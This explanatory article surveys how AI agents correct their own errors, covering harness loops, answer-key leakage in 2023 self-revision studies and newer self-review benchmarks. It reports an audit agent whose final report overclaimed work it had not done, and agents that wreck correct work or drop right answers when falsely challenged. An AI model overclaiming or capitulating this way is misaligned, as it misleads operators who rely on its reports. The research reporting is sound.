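# How AI agents correct their own errors, and when they depend on a human operator

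## What it means for an agent to correct its own errors

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing actions, using tools and reading the results. A job such as fixing a bug or compiling a quarterly report may take hundreds of steps, and some of them go wrong. The agent's recovery is usually called self-correction, whether the agent found the mistake itself, a failed test exposed it, or a person told the agent that something looked off. The finished work can be identical in all three cases, but anyone deciding how much to supervise an agent needs to know whether the mistake would have gone uncorrected with nobody watching.

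### The loop and the harness

By itself, a language model only turns text into more text. Developers make it into an agent by wrapping it in a program that calls it repeatedly. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes one such loop. The program sends the conversation so far to the model, which either requests a tool (to open a file, run a command or search the web, for example) or gives a final answer. If the model requests a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation, checks whether the conversation has grown too long, and calls the model again. The trajectory of the run is the time-ordered record of the agent's reasoning, its actions and their results.

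*Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, uses the word "agent" only for systems in which the model directs its own process. If a programmer has fixed the path in code, the guide calls the system a workflow. It also says that an agent must get "ground truth" from its environment at each step, such as the result of running code, to judge its progress.

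The harness is the software around the model. It runs the loop, supplies tools and memory, and enforces rules. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) summarizes this as agent = model + harness, though *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) cautions that the meaning of this new term is still settling. In the definition from *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines when validation runs, how the system recovers from failures and when it may stop, all of which bear on error correction. A harness can also leave those decisions to the model. In the loop from *Agents' Last Exam*, the run ends when the model chooses to deliver. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) describes the alternative, a verifier that checks whether the agent accomplished the task instead of relying on the model's claim that it did.

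The operator is the person who runs or supervises the agent and can stop, redirect or correct it.

### Four jobs

To correct an error, an agent must notice that something is wrong, locate the mistake, repair it, and confirm that the work can continue or stop. Psychologists who study human error have long separated the first three steps. *Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005), a review of that literature, reports a division into detection, identification and recovery, and adds that a person can detect an error without identifying it, or identify it without recovering from it. For agents, confirmation should be treated as a separate step because an agent that wrongly concludes it has finished will stop, and nobody else may check the work.

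Any of the four can be done by the model, a mechanical check such as a script that compares two numbers, a second model, or a person. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) organizes its survey around a similar division. One model writes, a critic gives feedback and a refiner makes the repair, which the survey compares to a patient, a doctor and a treatment. A single model can fill all three roles.

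There is decent evidence that the jobs come apart in language models too. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three older models a set of school mathematics problems and then tested each on the ones it had got wrong. GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled 81.5% of its wrong solutions as wrong but repaired only 26.8% of them. Claude 3 Haiku recognised just 10.1% and yet repaired 29.1%, apparently because solving a problem again sometimes gives the right answer whether or not the model has seen the flaw. (The detection figures need some care. Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that called everything wrong would have scored 100%.)

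*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) gives a clearer example of noticing errors without repairing them. A small separate classifier, reading the model's internal activations, flagged 178 real arithmetic errors and raised 22 false alarms. The researchers then prompted the model to recheck the flagged steps, and with the best wording it fixed 11.8% of the errors.

It is less clear how much it helps to know where the mistake is, and the benefit presumably depends on how the mistake was located. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) calls locating the error "the binding constraint", based on earlier work in which models could repair errors that were pointed out to them but could not reliably find them. The gain in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) was modest, though. GPT-4o-mini repaired 16.9% of its wrong solutions when told only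 that they were wrong, and 19.9% when a detector also marked the suspect words. In Li's experiment, the models located their own errors, and two of the three then did worse than with no hint. The third, DeepSeek-Chat, went from 5 repairs in 30 to 8, although Li writes that hints hurt every model.

When the model that did the work also confirms it, its report can overclaim. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) includes a security audit in which Claude Fable 5 opened 41 of 100 files, caught none of the four defects that the researchers had planted, and delivered a final report that they classed as an overclaim. They picked that run as a clear illustration, so it isn't evidence of how common such reports are.

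### One wrong figure, corrected three ways

Suppose a company has an agent write its quarterly report. The ledger lists revenue as 4,180,000, but the agent types 4,810,000. The error can be corrected in at least three ways, and the four jobs are divided differently in each.

| What sets off the correction | Notices | Locates | Repairs | Confirms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The agent rereads its draft | agent | agent | agent | agent |
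| (b) The report fails a reconciliation against the ledger | script | script and agent | agent | script |
| (c) The operator asks "are you sure?" | operator | agent | agent | operator |

In (a), the agent compares its draft with the ledger figure still in its context, sees the swapped digits and fixes them. This works because the error is a slip, meaning that the agent had the right figure but wrote down a different one. If it had instead mistaken the bookings table for the revenue table and copied the number accurately, it would have found a perfect match on rereading. Researchers who study human error call this a mistake, which means correctly carrying out the wrong plan. Blavier and colleagues cite the view that a person's own internal feedback detects only slips. People discover mistakes when something outside them contradicts or blocks the action.

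Financial agents' errors seem to come mostly from problems with their evidence. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 190 agent runs that had ended in a wrong answer and traced 76% of them to missing, wrong or unsupported evidence, and only two runs to arithmetic or accounting slips. One agent, asked how Walmart's domestic and international operations had performed, queried the wrong income table and reported that income outside the United States had fallen 8.9%, when it had risen 65.6%. A language model classified the errors and no person validated its labels, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that an agent rereading its draft will miss many of its errors.

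In (b), a script adds up the quarter's ledger entries, compares the total with the figure in the report, and fails because they differ by 630,000. The difference also helps locate the error, since bookkeepers know that a gap divisible by nine is a sign of swapped digits. The agent reopens the ledger and corrects the figure, the script passes when it runs again, and the agent continues. The reconciliation is an external check, meaning a signal about correctness that does not come from the agent's own judgement.

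Control engineering also requires a sensor whose reading the controller does not set. A thermostat that wrote its own temperature readings could leave the house cold. An essay from the University of Houston explains negative feedback through a helmsman, who keeps comparing the boat's actual direction with the intended one and steers to reduce the difference. According to The Open University, the anti-aircraft predictor that the mathematician Norbert Wiener described got its feedback from the aircraft's motion across the sky, outside the machine. The ledger total is a good sensor for the report as long as the agent cannot edit the ledger and the script does not fetch its comparison figure from the place where the agent went wrong. Guan and colleagues make the related point that rerunning an agent's own calculation can reproduce the number perfectly without showing that the inputs were right.

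In (c) the operator reads the draft, thinks that revenue looks high, and types "are you sure?". The agent reopens the ledger, finds the swapped digits and corrects them. The agent does all the visible work, and the question contains no information about the error, but the correction still depends on the operator, who chose when to ask because the figure looked wrong. Without the question, the draft would have gone out with revenue of 4,810,000.

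It is possible to put a rough number on that contribution. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, had small open models answer multiple-choice questions and then challenged every answer with the words "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?". If *a* is the share of answers that were right at first, *c* the share of wrong answers that the challenge turns right, and *k* the share of right answers that it turns wrong, accuracy changes by

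(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*.

For one model, Qwen3-4B, with room to reason at length before settling, *a* was 66.0%, *c* 43.2% and *k* 13.6%, which gives a gain of 5.7 points. On those rates a blanket challenge helps only while first-try accuracy is below *c*/(*c* + *k*), about 76%. Now imagine an operator who challenges only the wrong answers. The second term vanishes and the gain becomes 14.7 points. The model and the words are the same, and the extra 9 points come entirely from knowing which answers to question. (An experimenter who consults an answer key, the list of known right answers, before deciding whether to ask for another try brings in the same knowledge.)

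Being asked "are you sure?" doesn't tell a model whether its answer is wrong. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which that question alone flipped 46% of answers on average across ten models, and *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) notes that a single flip rate counts both self-corrections and capitulations. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) found that repeating short factual questions corrected almost no wrong answers. Of 81 errors by Qwen2.5-7B that had survived one repeat of the question, further repeats corrected two, while stating the correct answer corrected between 75% and 95%, depending on the phrasing. Lee's much better results probably came partly from giving the models room to reason, since the gain for Qwen3-4B disappeared when replies were limited to 96 tokens (word fragments). An agent that can reopen a ledger is better placed to correct its errors than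 a model that can consult only its memory.

Agents also give in to false challenges that they cannot check. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this with a benchmark in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*. They let agents reach a correct state, then blamed that work for a later problem and withheld the facts needed to check the claim. Across 14 models in the Claude Code harness, the agents damaged correct work in 12.5% to 60% of runs.

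### Absent from the run, present in the design

Correction is internal when the system (the model and its harness) detects an error, repairs it and confirms the repair during the run, without a person doing any of these steps. It is operator-dependent when a person detects the error, repairs it or decides that the work is finished. Pointing to the faulty line counts as detecting the error. Cases (a) and (b) are internal, even though the check in (b) lies outside the model, and case (c) is operator-dependent. If the harness automatically sent "are you sure?" after every draft, a correction that followed could count as internal, provided the system also confirmed the repair.

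Case (b) also depends on a person, though that person takes no part in today's run. Last month, an accountant decided that reported revenue must equal the ledger total, chose which accounts to add up and set how large a difference to tolerate. If the accountant forgot to subtract refunds, the script will reject a correct figure and accept an inflated one, and the agent will change a correct report until it is wrong. Relying on the accountant's earlier decisions is design-time dependence, whereas relying on the operator in (c) is run-time dependence.

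People who build self-correcting loops generally acknowledge that the loops depend partly on human decisions. In *Practical Loop Engineering*, Osmani (2026) defines a loop as a "self-correcting feedback cycle", but says he fully delegates a task only when he has a very clear idea of its stopping conditions and constraints. In Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the user defines what "done" looks like and documents how to verify it before the routine runs without asking for permission. According to *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), reliability still depends on the model's judgement together with policies, verification oracles and review gates that people designed.

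A correction counts as internal here if no person steps in while the agent is running. This definition is practical because a complete trajectory shows whether anyone stepped in. It also allows for human judgement at the design stage. People choose every agent's task, tools and training, so no correction would count as internal if the definition excluded those choices.

Design-time dependence matters when someone wants to apply a result to new work. Running the same tasks with and without the operator's interventions measures what the operator adds during the run. An agent may do very well on that comparison in a domain where somebody has already written the reconciliation script, but on a job with no script, the same agent would be back to rereading its own draft. The two kinds of dependence still require very different amounts of human work, since an accountant's afternoon of work can serve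 thousands of runs, while an operator who checks drafts has to read every one.

### Two things that are easily confused with self-correction

Self-correction is different from corrigibility, the term AI safety researchers use for a system's disposition to let people change it, redirect it or shut it down. A fully corrigible agent could stop at once when told to and accept every edit, yet never catch an error of its own. Accepting every correction also does not make the work more accurate, since the agents that dismantled correct work when falsely accused were, if anything, too easy to correct.

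The other source of confusion is improvement between runs, which the literature does not always separate from self-correction. Pan and colleagues' survey of self-correction includes "training-time correction" along with methods that revise an output after the model has produced it. In training-time correction, feedback on past outputs changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, before deployment. Training on logged errors might make next quarter's agent less likely to swap two digits, but it does not correct the report that has already gone out with 4,810,000 in it.

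## Experiments in which an answer key decided when to stop

In March 2023, three research teams published methods in which a language model criticises and then revises its own work, and all three reported large gains. That October, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported that two of the teams had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, and that the gains disappeared without the answer key.

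The models in these experiments are long obsolete, and the next section covers newer ones. The experiments are still worth studying because the model seemed to correct its errors entirely by itself, until a second team worked out how much the corrections had depended on the answer key.

### Three methods for criticising and revising

The simplest of the three is Recursive Criticism and Improvement (RCI), which Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023) introduced in *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*. After the model answers a question, one prompt tells it to "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", and a second tells it to improve the answer based on those problems. The two prompts can be repeated. Kim and colleagues tested RCI with GPT-3.5 on eight sets of arithmetic and common-sense questions, allowing at most two rounds, and accuracy rose on all eight. It rose from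 78.0% to 85.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, and from 48.8% to 61.8% on StrategyQA, a set of common-sense questions.

They also used RCI to operate simulated web pages. The model revised each proposed action, up to three times, until the software could execute it. This loop didn't use an answer key.

Reflexion, from Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), adds a memory. An actor (a language model) attempts the task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt fails, a language model writes a short note about what went wrong, and the actor tries again with the note in its context. The memory holds one to three notes. In one run, the task was to use a desk lamp to examine a mug in a simulated house. The actor picked up the mug, went to the wrong desk and failed. The note recorded that the lamp was on desk 1, and on the second attempt the actor went there first and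 succeeded.

Shinn and colleagues reported that Reflexion completed 130 of 134 household tasks of this kind. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, it solved 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. On 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, it raised the score of GPT-4 with a search tool from 39% to 51%. The design is still in use. For example, *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) includes a Reflexion agent that keeps up to three notes.

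The evaluator was different for each kind of task. For the household tasks, one version of the evaluator counted an attempt as failing if the agent got the same response to the same action more than three times in a row, or took more than 30 actions. For programming, the model wrote its own tests and the evaluator ran them. For HotPotQA, the evaluator compared the agent's answer with the correct one.

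In the third method, Self-Refine, the same model writes a draft, comments on it, and revises it. In the version that Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) tested, the model revises with all the earlier drafts and comments in view. It stops after four rounds, or earlier if its own comments indicate that the work is good enough. Across seven tasks, the average gain was about 20 percentage points. GPT-4's score for writing dialogue, based on which of two replies judges preferred, rose from 25.4 to 74.6.

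Mathematics was the exception, as GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1% and GPT-3.5 did not improve. Madaan and colleagues explained that the models could not tell whether a solution contained an error. ChatGPT commented "everything looks good" on 94% of its solutions, although about a quarter of them were wrong, so it must have approved at least three-quarters of the wrong ones. When an outside source told the model that an answer was wrong, the gain grew to more than five points.

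### The same loop without the key

RCI's gains on arithmetic and common-sense questions depended on a similar outside source. Kim and colleagues' program compared each answer with the correct one and ended the loop if they matched. Kim and colleagues disclosed this, describing the correct answer as another source of feedback. They also reported that without it, RCI only equalled ordinary prompting on half of the question sets and did worse on the rest. But they put those results in an appendix and the gains in the main tables.

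Huang and colleagues ran the revision loop with and without the answer key. With the key, a program checked each answer and stopped the revision once the answer was right. Without it, the model reviewed every answer and decided whether to keep it, with no outside signal, which they call intrinsic self-correction. GPT-3.5 answered all 1,319 GSM8K test questions and 1,221 multiple-choice questions from CommonSenseQA. To save money, they gave GPT-4 a random 200 from each. Both models also answered 100 HotPotQA questions from memory.

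| Accuracy (%) | First answer | Revised with key | No key, round 1 | No key, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotPotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotPotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

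In every row, the score ends above its starting point with the answer key and below it without the key. Some of the differences are too small to mean much (GPT-3.5 loses a single question on HotPotQA), but GPT-4 loses a net 13 questions out of 200 on GSM8K.

In one failure, GPT-3.5 reviewed a correct answer and replaced it with a wrong one. The problem was to calculate how much a man spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated $2.50 a day and $75 in total. When asked to find problems with its answer, it wrote that a pack of four lasts two days, halved the number of days to account for this, and changed the total to $37.50. This was wrong because the daily price already accounted for the pack size. The review reads like a careful correction and includes an apology for the supposed mistake.

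The wording of the prompt probably made matters worse, since "find problems with your answer" implies that there are some. When the answer key decides when to stop, the model gets this prompt only after a wrong answer, so the implication is always true. Without the key, the model also gets it after right answers. This may help explain GPT-3.5's sharp drop in accuracy on CommonSenseQA, where the wrong options often look plausible and a model looking for a problem can easily find a reason to switch.

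Huang and colleagues therefore tried more neutral wordings on two other models. With the best wording, "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation", GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K went from 91.5% to 91.0% after two rounds, a difference of one question. Llama-2, a weaker model, fell from 62.0% to 41.5% with the same prompt. The wording affected how much accuracy fell, but none of the wordings they tried improved it.

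### Why revision can lower accuracy

The sum in the previous section for an operator who challenges every answer also applies to a model that reviews every answer itself. As before, *a* is the share of answers that are right at first. With *r* for the repair rate (the share of wrong answers put right) and *d* for the damage rate (the share of right answers spoiled),

accuracy after revision = *a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)*r*.

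This is higher than *a* only if

*r*/*d* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

The right-hand side is the number of correct answers for each wrong one, and it rises steeply as a model improves. At 90% accuracy it is 9, so the model's repair rate has to be more than nine times its damage rate. Out of 100 answers, 90 are correct and 10 are wrong. If the model repairs four of the wrong answers but spoils five of the correct ones, it ends up with 89 correct, one fewer than it started with.

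At GPT-4's starting accuracy of 95.5%, a reviewer must repair wrong answers at about 21 times the rate at which it spoils right ones to avoid lowering accuracy. Even a reviewer that repaired every error would lower accuracy if it spoiled more than 4.7% of the right answers. A strong model's few remaining errors are presumably the hard ones, so its repair rate may well fall as the required ratio rises.

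In rough counts, GPT-4 first answered 191 of 200 GSM8K questions correctly and 9 incorrectly. With the answer key it finished with 195 right, so it repaired four of the nine wrong answers (44%). Without the key it finished with 178 right. If it repaired the same four, it must have spoiled 17 of the 191 right answers (8.9%). Spoiling more than four was enough to leave it with fewer right answers than it started with.

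With the answer key, *d* is zero because the program never reopens a right answer. The formula then becomes *a* + (1 − *a*)*r*, which cannot be lower than *a*. Revision therefore cannot reduce accuracy, and even random guessing can raise it. CommonSenseQA questions have five options. A program that picked an untried option at random whenever the key rejected an answer would repair half of the errors on average in two rounds, which would lift GPT-3.5's 75.8% to 87.9%. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% by criticizing and revising its answers.

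Random guessing would fix almost no errors on GSM8K, where the answer can be any number, so the 35% of errors that GPT-3.5 repaired there are better evidence of ability. They suggest that a model can often fix an answer once something else has established that it is wrong. This result is useful if a reliable check will be available when the model is in use, but it doesn't show how the model will handle a question nobody has the answer to. Huang and colleagues point out that someone who already has the answers has little reason to ask a language model.

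### Extra attempts and better instructions

Revision also gives a model more attempts, and several attempts are usually better than one, even without criticism. Huang and colleagues tested this by comparing multi-agent debate, a method from another team, with a majority vote. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. In a majority vote, the model answers the question several times independently, and the most common answer becomes the final one.

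On GSM8K, a single GPT-3.5 answer was right 76.7% of the time. Three copies debating for two rounds, which produces nine responses, reached 83.0%, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%. Debate did only slightly better than a vote over three answers (82.5%), which used a third as many responses. Huang and colleagues conclude that debate works by finding agreement among several answers, much as a vote does, but less efficiently. A method that revises answers should therefore be compared with other ways of using the same number of model calls. RCI's two rounds, for example, take five calls where an ordinary answer takes one.

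Revision can also look better than it is when the first prompt leaves out part of the task. One of the seven tasks in Self-Refine was to write text using 20 to 30 given words, and the score was the share of those words that appeared. The first prompt included examples but no instruction to use every word. That requirement became clear only after the first draft, when later prompts had the model identify the missing words. Madaan and colleagues reported an improvement from 44.0% to 67.0% on this task. When Huang and colleagues reran the same prompts with a later version of GPT-3.5, the score rose from 53.0% to 61.1%.

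They then added to the first prompt an instruction to write a paragraph that includes all the words. The first drafts scored 81.8%, better than either set of revised drafts. Revising them with Self-Refine's steps lowered the score to 75.1% and raised the number of calls from one to seven.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem with the dialogue task while preparing *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a critical survey of the field. Self-Refine first prompted the model to write replies that were "not interesting" and "not very engaging", and its feedback step then scored them on how interesting and engaging they were. Some of GPT-4's 49-point gain came from removing faults that the researchers had asked for, though it is hard to say how much GPT-4 would have gained with a sensible first prompt.

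### Conditions for a fair claim

Kamoi and colleagues reviewed research published up to May 2024 and concluded that no major study had shown a model correcting itself on general tasks using only feedback it had been prompted to write. They saw feedback as the main obstacle, because models could revise their answers well enough when given reliable feedback but struggled to produce it themselves.

The survey did find that self-correction worked when reliable feedback came from outside the model, for instance from running a program, or after training on large collections of feedback, often more than 100,000 examples. It also worked on a few tasks where checking is much easier than answering. For example, a model asked to name politicians born in New York can check each name separately, which is easier than producing a correct list in one go.

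Kamoi and colleagues also count including given words among these easy-to-check tasks. Huang and colleagues found that revision made a good first draft worse on that task, which suggests some caution. A few lines of code can reliably check whether a word is present, but a model that could in principle do the same check may still do it badly, or break something else while fixing what it found.

Much of the disagreement in this literature arose because researchers tested different claims under the same name. Kamoi and colleagues separate three claims and set conditions for each.

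| Claim | What the first attempt needs | What revision has to beat |
|---|---|---|
| The model can correct itself unaided | The same model and information as the revision, and a strong prompt | Its own first answers |
| The model can correct itself with outside help, such as tools or extra training | The same help, as far as a first attempt can use it | Its own first answers |
| Revision gives better final results than other methods | No special condition | Strong alternatives at a similar cost |

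Some systems answer from memory and then search the web to check what they wrote. If accuracy improves, the gain may come from the search itself, since the model could have searched before answering. Kamoi and colleagues accept comparing accuracy before and after the check as fair when the check consists of running code, because a program has to be written before it can be run.

All three claims rule out answer keys, and researchers must state which claim they are testing. The survey also recommends measuring the feedback directly, for example by counting how often the model correctly identifies an error, because the final score can be good even when the feedback is poor, if the model revises well. Researchers who report that self-correction fails must have used strong prompts for the revision, and must say so if the test withheld tools that would be available in practice.

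The three 2023 methods fare quite differently by these standards, and Reflexion fares differently from task to task. It relied on the answer key for its HotPotQA result but not for its programming results, where the model itself wrote the tests that ended the loop. An agent could write such tests on a real job. Whoever or whatever decides when to stop is part of the corrector, so a result carries over to new work only if the same way of deciding is available there.

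Shinn and colleagues measured how much the stopping decision mattered. On 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, GPT-4 alone solved 60% and Reflexion solved 68%. When they removed the tests but kept the written reflections, the score fell to 52%. The agent could no longer detect when a program was already correct, so it kept editing and broke working code.

Tests weren't always enough, either. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, 16.3% of the programs that passed all of the model's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. Reflexion accepted those wrong programs and stopped revising them. It solved 77.1% of the problems, three percentage points below GPT-4 without revision.

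## Models that review their own answers without outside help

Newer models correct themselves better than those of 2023 did, but only on some tasks. When an answer is easy to check, they can find and fix many of their errors without outside feedback. On other questions they still replace right answers with wrong ones, in some cases more often than they correct wrong ones.

### Answers that are easy to check

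*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on six benchmarks. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer and then revised it, without tools, an answer key or human feedback.

The largest gains came on Boolean satisfiability (SAT) puzzles. In each puzzle, the model has to set every variable to true or false so that a list of conditions, called clauses, all hold. A typical clause is "x17 is true or x18 is false". One puzzle has 19 variables and 40 clauses. There are 524,288 ways to set the variables, so finding a solution can be hard, but checking a proposed one takes only 40 short steps.

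Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 177 of the 234 puzzles at the first attempt (75.64%) and 219 after reviewing its answers (93.59%). It corrected 42 of its 57 wrong answers and kept all the right ones. The same model scored slightly lower after review on the multiple-choice questions in BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Of 400 answers, it corrected 51 (12.75%) and changed 53 from right to wrong (13.25%).

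The repair and damage rates below follow from the shares of repaired and spoiled answers that Stav and colleagues report.

| Model | SAT accuracy, before and after (%) | SAT repair / damage rate | BBEH choice accuracy, before and after (%) | BBEH choice repair / damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6, 65.0 | 50% / 6% | 27.8, 26.5 | 12% / 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6, 93.6 | 74% / 0% | 35.0, 34.5 | 20% / 38% |
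| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6, 92.7 | 68% / under 1% | 39.0, 42.8 | 11% / 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7, 82.9 | 58% / under 1% | 42.0, 47.8 | 27% / 23% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0, 100 | 100% / 0% | 84.0, 85.1 | 25% / 3% |

All five models improved on SAT. They all made statistically significant gains on the short-answer BBEH questions, but only DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did so on the multiple-choice ones.

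SAT is different because checking each clause proves an answer right or wrong. If every clause holds, the model has no reason to change its answer, and any clause that fails shows which variables to look at. Recommending a film, one of the BBEH tasks, has no comparable check, so the model can only answer the question again and choose between its answers.

Stav and colleagues looked for the same pattern within BBEH. They had two language models rate how easy it is to verify answers in each of its 23 sub-tasks, and sub-tasks with higher ratings tended to gain more from review (a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match). Film recommendations had one of the lowest ratings and lost 4.3 points on average. But a sub-task about matching brackets had the highest rating and gained only 3.1 points, while the largest gain, 16.2 points, was on logic puzzles with a middling rating. Those puzzles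 require a lot of reasoning, and sub-tasks that required more reasoning also tended to gain more.

### Gains without much correction

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level questions that these models mostly get wrong. All five scored higher after review, but the gains don't show that the models could tell right answers from wrong ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 first answered 22 of 200 questions correctly. On review it changed 17 of those 22 to wrong answers and corrected 22 of the 178 wrong ones, ending with 27 right. DeepSeek V3.1 made a statistically significant gain, from 27 right to 40, but it also changed 17 of its original 27 right answers to wrong ones.

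This is possible because, at 11% accuracy, the score holds steady when the repair rate is only about 0.12 times the damage rate. Such a model can gain even if it is six times as likely to spoil a right answer as to repair a wrong one. Haiku's review was close to answering the questions again from scratch.

The prompt may have added to the damage. On Humanity's Last Exam, it told the model to identify flaws in the proposed solution and didn't mention that there might be none. The more neutral BBEH prompt told the model not to assume the answer was either correct or wrong, and allowed the reply "No errors found."

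*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024), an early reply to the negative results, claimed that models can correct themselves if the prompt is neutrally worded and the temperature is zero, which makes the model choose its most likely next word each time. It tested four models and gave no error bars. Stav and colleagues used zero temperature throughout, and with the neutral BBEH prompt Haiku still changed 38% of its right answers to wrong ones, so the two conditions may help but clearly aren't enough.

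Models can also rewrite answers habitually when they review them. In a version of the word game Codenames, the model must give a one-word clue that points to three words on a board and away from three others. Haiku changed 98.7% of its clues on review, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. Gemini 3 Pro changed 38.4% of its clues and improved.

Some of the gains might disappear under Kamoi and colleagues' conditions for a fair test. The first SAT prompt asked for an assignment that satisfies every clause, but only the review prompt explained how to check an assignment clause by clause. Adding that procedure to the first prompt might have produced part of the improvement without any review. For BBEH multiple choice, the first prompt required a single-letter answer, while the final one told the model it could think step by step. Stav and colleagues checked that the review prompts added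 no information about the task, but they did not compare review with other ways of using the same amount of computation, such as a majority vote over several first attempts.

### Whether stronger models repair fewer of their errors

A stronger model has fewer errors to repair, and those that remain may be harder. In Li's experiment on school mathematics, GPT-3.5-Turbo got 66.4% of the problems right and repaired 45 of its 168 errors, or 26.8%. DeepSeek-Chat, the strongest of the three models, got 94.0% right and repaired only 5 of its 30 errors, or 16.7%.

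Li explains this with the Error Depth Hypothesis, which holds that weaker models make more shallow errors, such as arithmetic slips, while stronger models make fewer but deeper ones, such as misreading the problem. Arithmetic slips accounted for 62% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's errors and 22% of DeepSeek-Chat's. However, the models classified their own errors, and no person checked the labels.

The hypothesis is plausible, but the measured difference is weak evidence for it. DeepSeek-Chat made so few errors that three more repairs would have erased the difference, and the 95% confidence interval for its repair rate (6% to 35%) includes GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate.

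In the results from Stav and colleagues, how well a model repairs its own errors seems to depend at least as much on the type of task as on the strength of the model. Gemini 3 Pro was by far the most accurate model on SAT and repaired all of its few errors. It was also the most accurate on BBEH questions with short written answers, but it repaired only 9% of its errors there, while the other models repaired 14% to 24% of theirs.

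Gemini 3 Pro also rarely changed right answers to wrong ones, which is probably the more important improvement. On SAT and BBEH, it never did this to more than 3.5% of its right answers. It started at 84% accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, so review could raise its score only if the share of wrong answers it corrected was more than 5.25 times the share of right answers it made wrong. The ratio was about seven, and its score rose by one percentage point.

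### Errors in the model's own output

A model may fail to correct an error because it can't produce the right answer, or because it can but doesn't go back to the error. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) separated these explanations by showing models the same error in two places.

In one condition, the user's message contained the error. For example, the user asked what 1 + 1 is and added that the answer is 3. In the other condition, Tsui began the model's reply with "The answer is 3", and the model continued from there. The model pointed out the mistake and gave the right answer when the error was in the user's message, but when the error was in its own reply, it stopped without correcting it.

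Tsui ran 2,047 such items, from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics, on 14 open models that don't produce long reasoning before they answer. He defines the "self-correction blind spot" as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own output) / (accuracy with the same error in the user's message).

A model's blind spot is the share of errors it can fix in a user's message but fails to fix in its own output. For example, a model that fixes 80% of the errors in the user's message and 40% of the same errors in its own output has a blind spot of 50%. The models' average blind spot was 64.5%. Two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

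The models clearly had the knowledge to fix many of these errors, partly because Tsui planted them. A model that would never work out 1 + 1 as 3 should be able to tell that 3 is wrong, but its natural errors often come from something it doesn't know or has misunderstood. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and put them in a user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these. He treats this as a lower bound on the share they had the knowledge to catch, and warns that 64.5% is not an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in practice.

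Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer on 4.5% of items when the error was in its own output, and on 79.3% when "Wait" followed the error. With reasoning mode on and no added word, it reached the right answer on 89.4%. Adding "But" or "However" also helped, though less.

This fix appears to take very little effort, but every test item contained an error. "Wait" therefore always came after a mistake, as RCI's "find problems" prompt did when an answer key controlled the loop. An agent's harness can't identify which steps are wrong, so it would have to insert the word after right and wrong steps alike. To learn whether that would help overall, researchers would also need to measure how often "Wait" turns right answers into wrong ones, and they can't do that using items with planted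 errors.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, had little or no blind spot, and some corrected their own errors slightly more often than they corrected a user's. Tsui traces the difference to training data. He counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "Hmm", in public datasets. The typical example contained none in five ordinary training sets, but 30 and 170 in two sets written by reasoning models. People who write example answers for training usually remove their false starts, so a model trained on their work sees very few corrections.

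To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. More than 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, yet the model corrected more of its own errors on the mathematical items. This suggests that it had learned to recheck its work in general.

Tsui also found a pattern in the activations of two small models that depended on whether the error was in the user's turn or the model's own. When he shifted the activations towards the pattern for errors in the user's turn, the models corrected more of their own errors. "Wait" barely changed this pattern, so the word seems to work in some other way.

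### Training models to correct themselves

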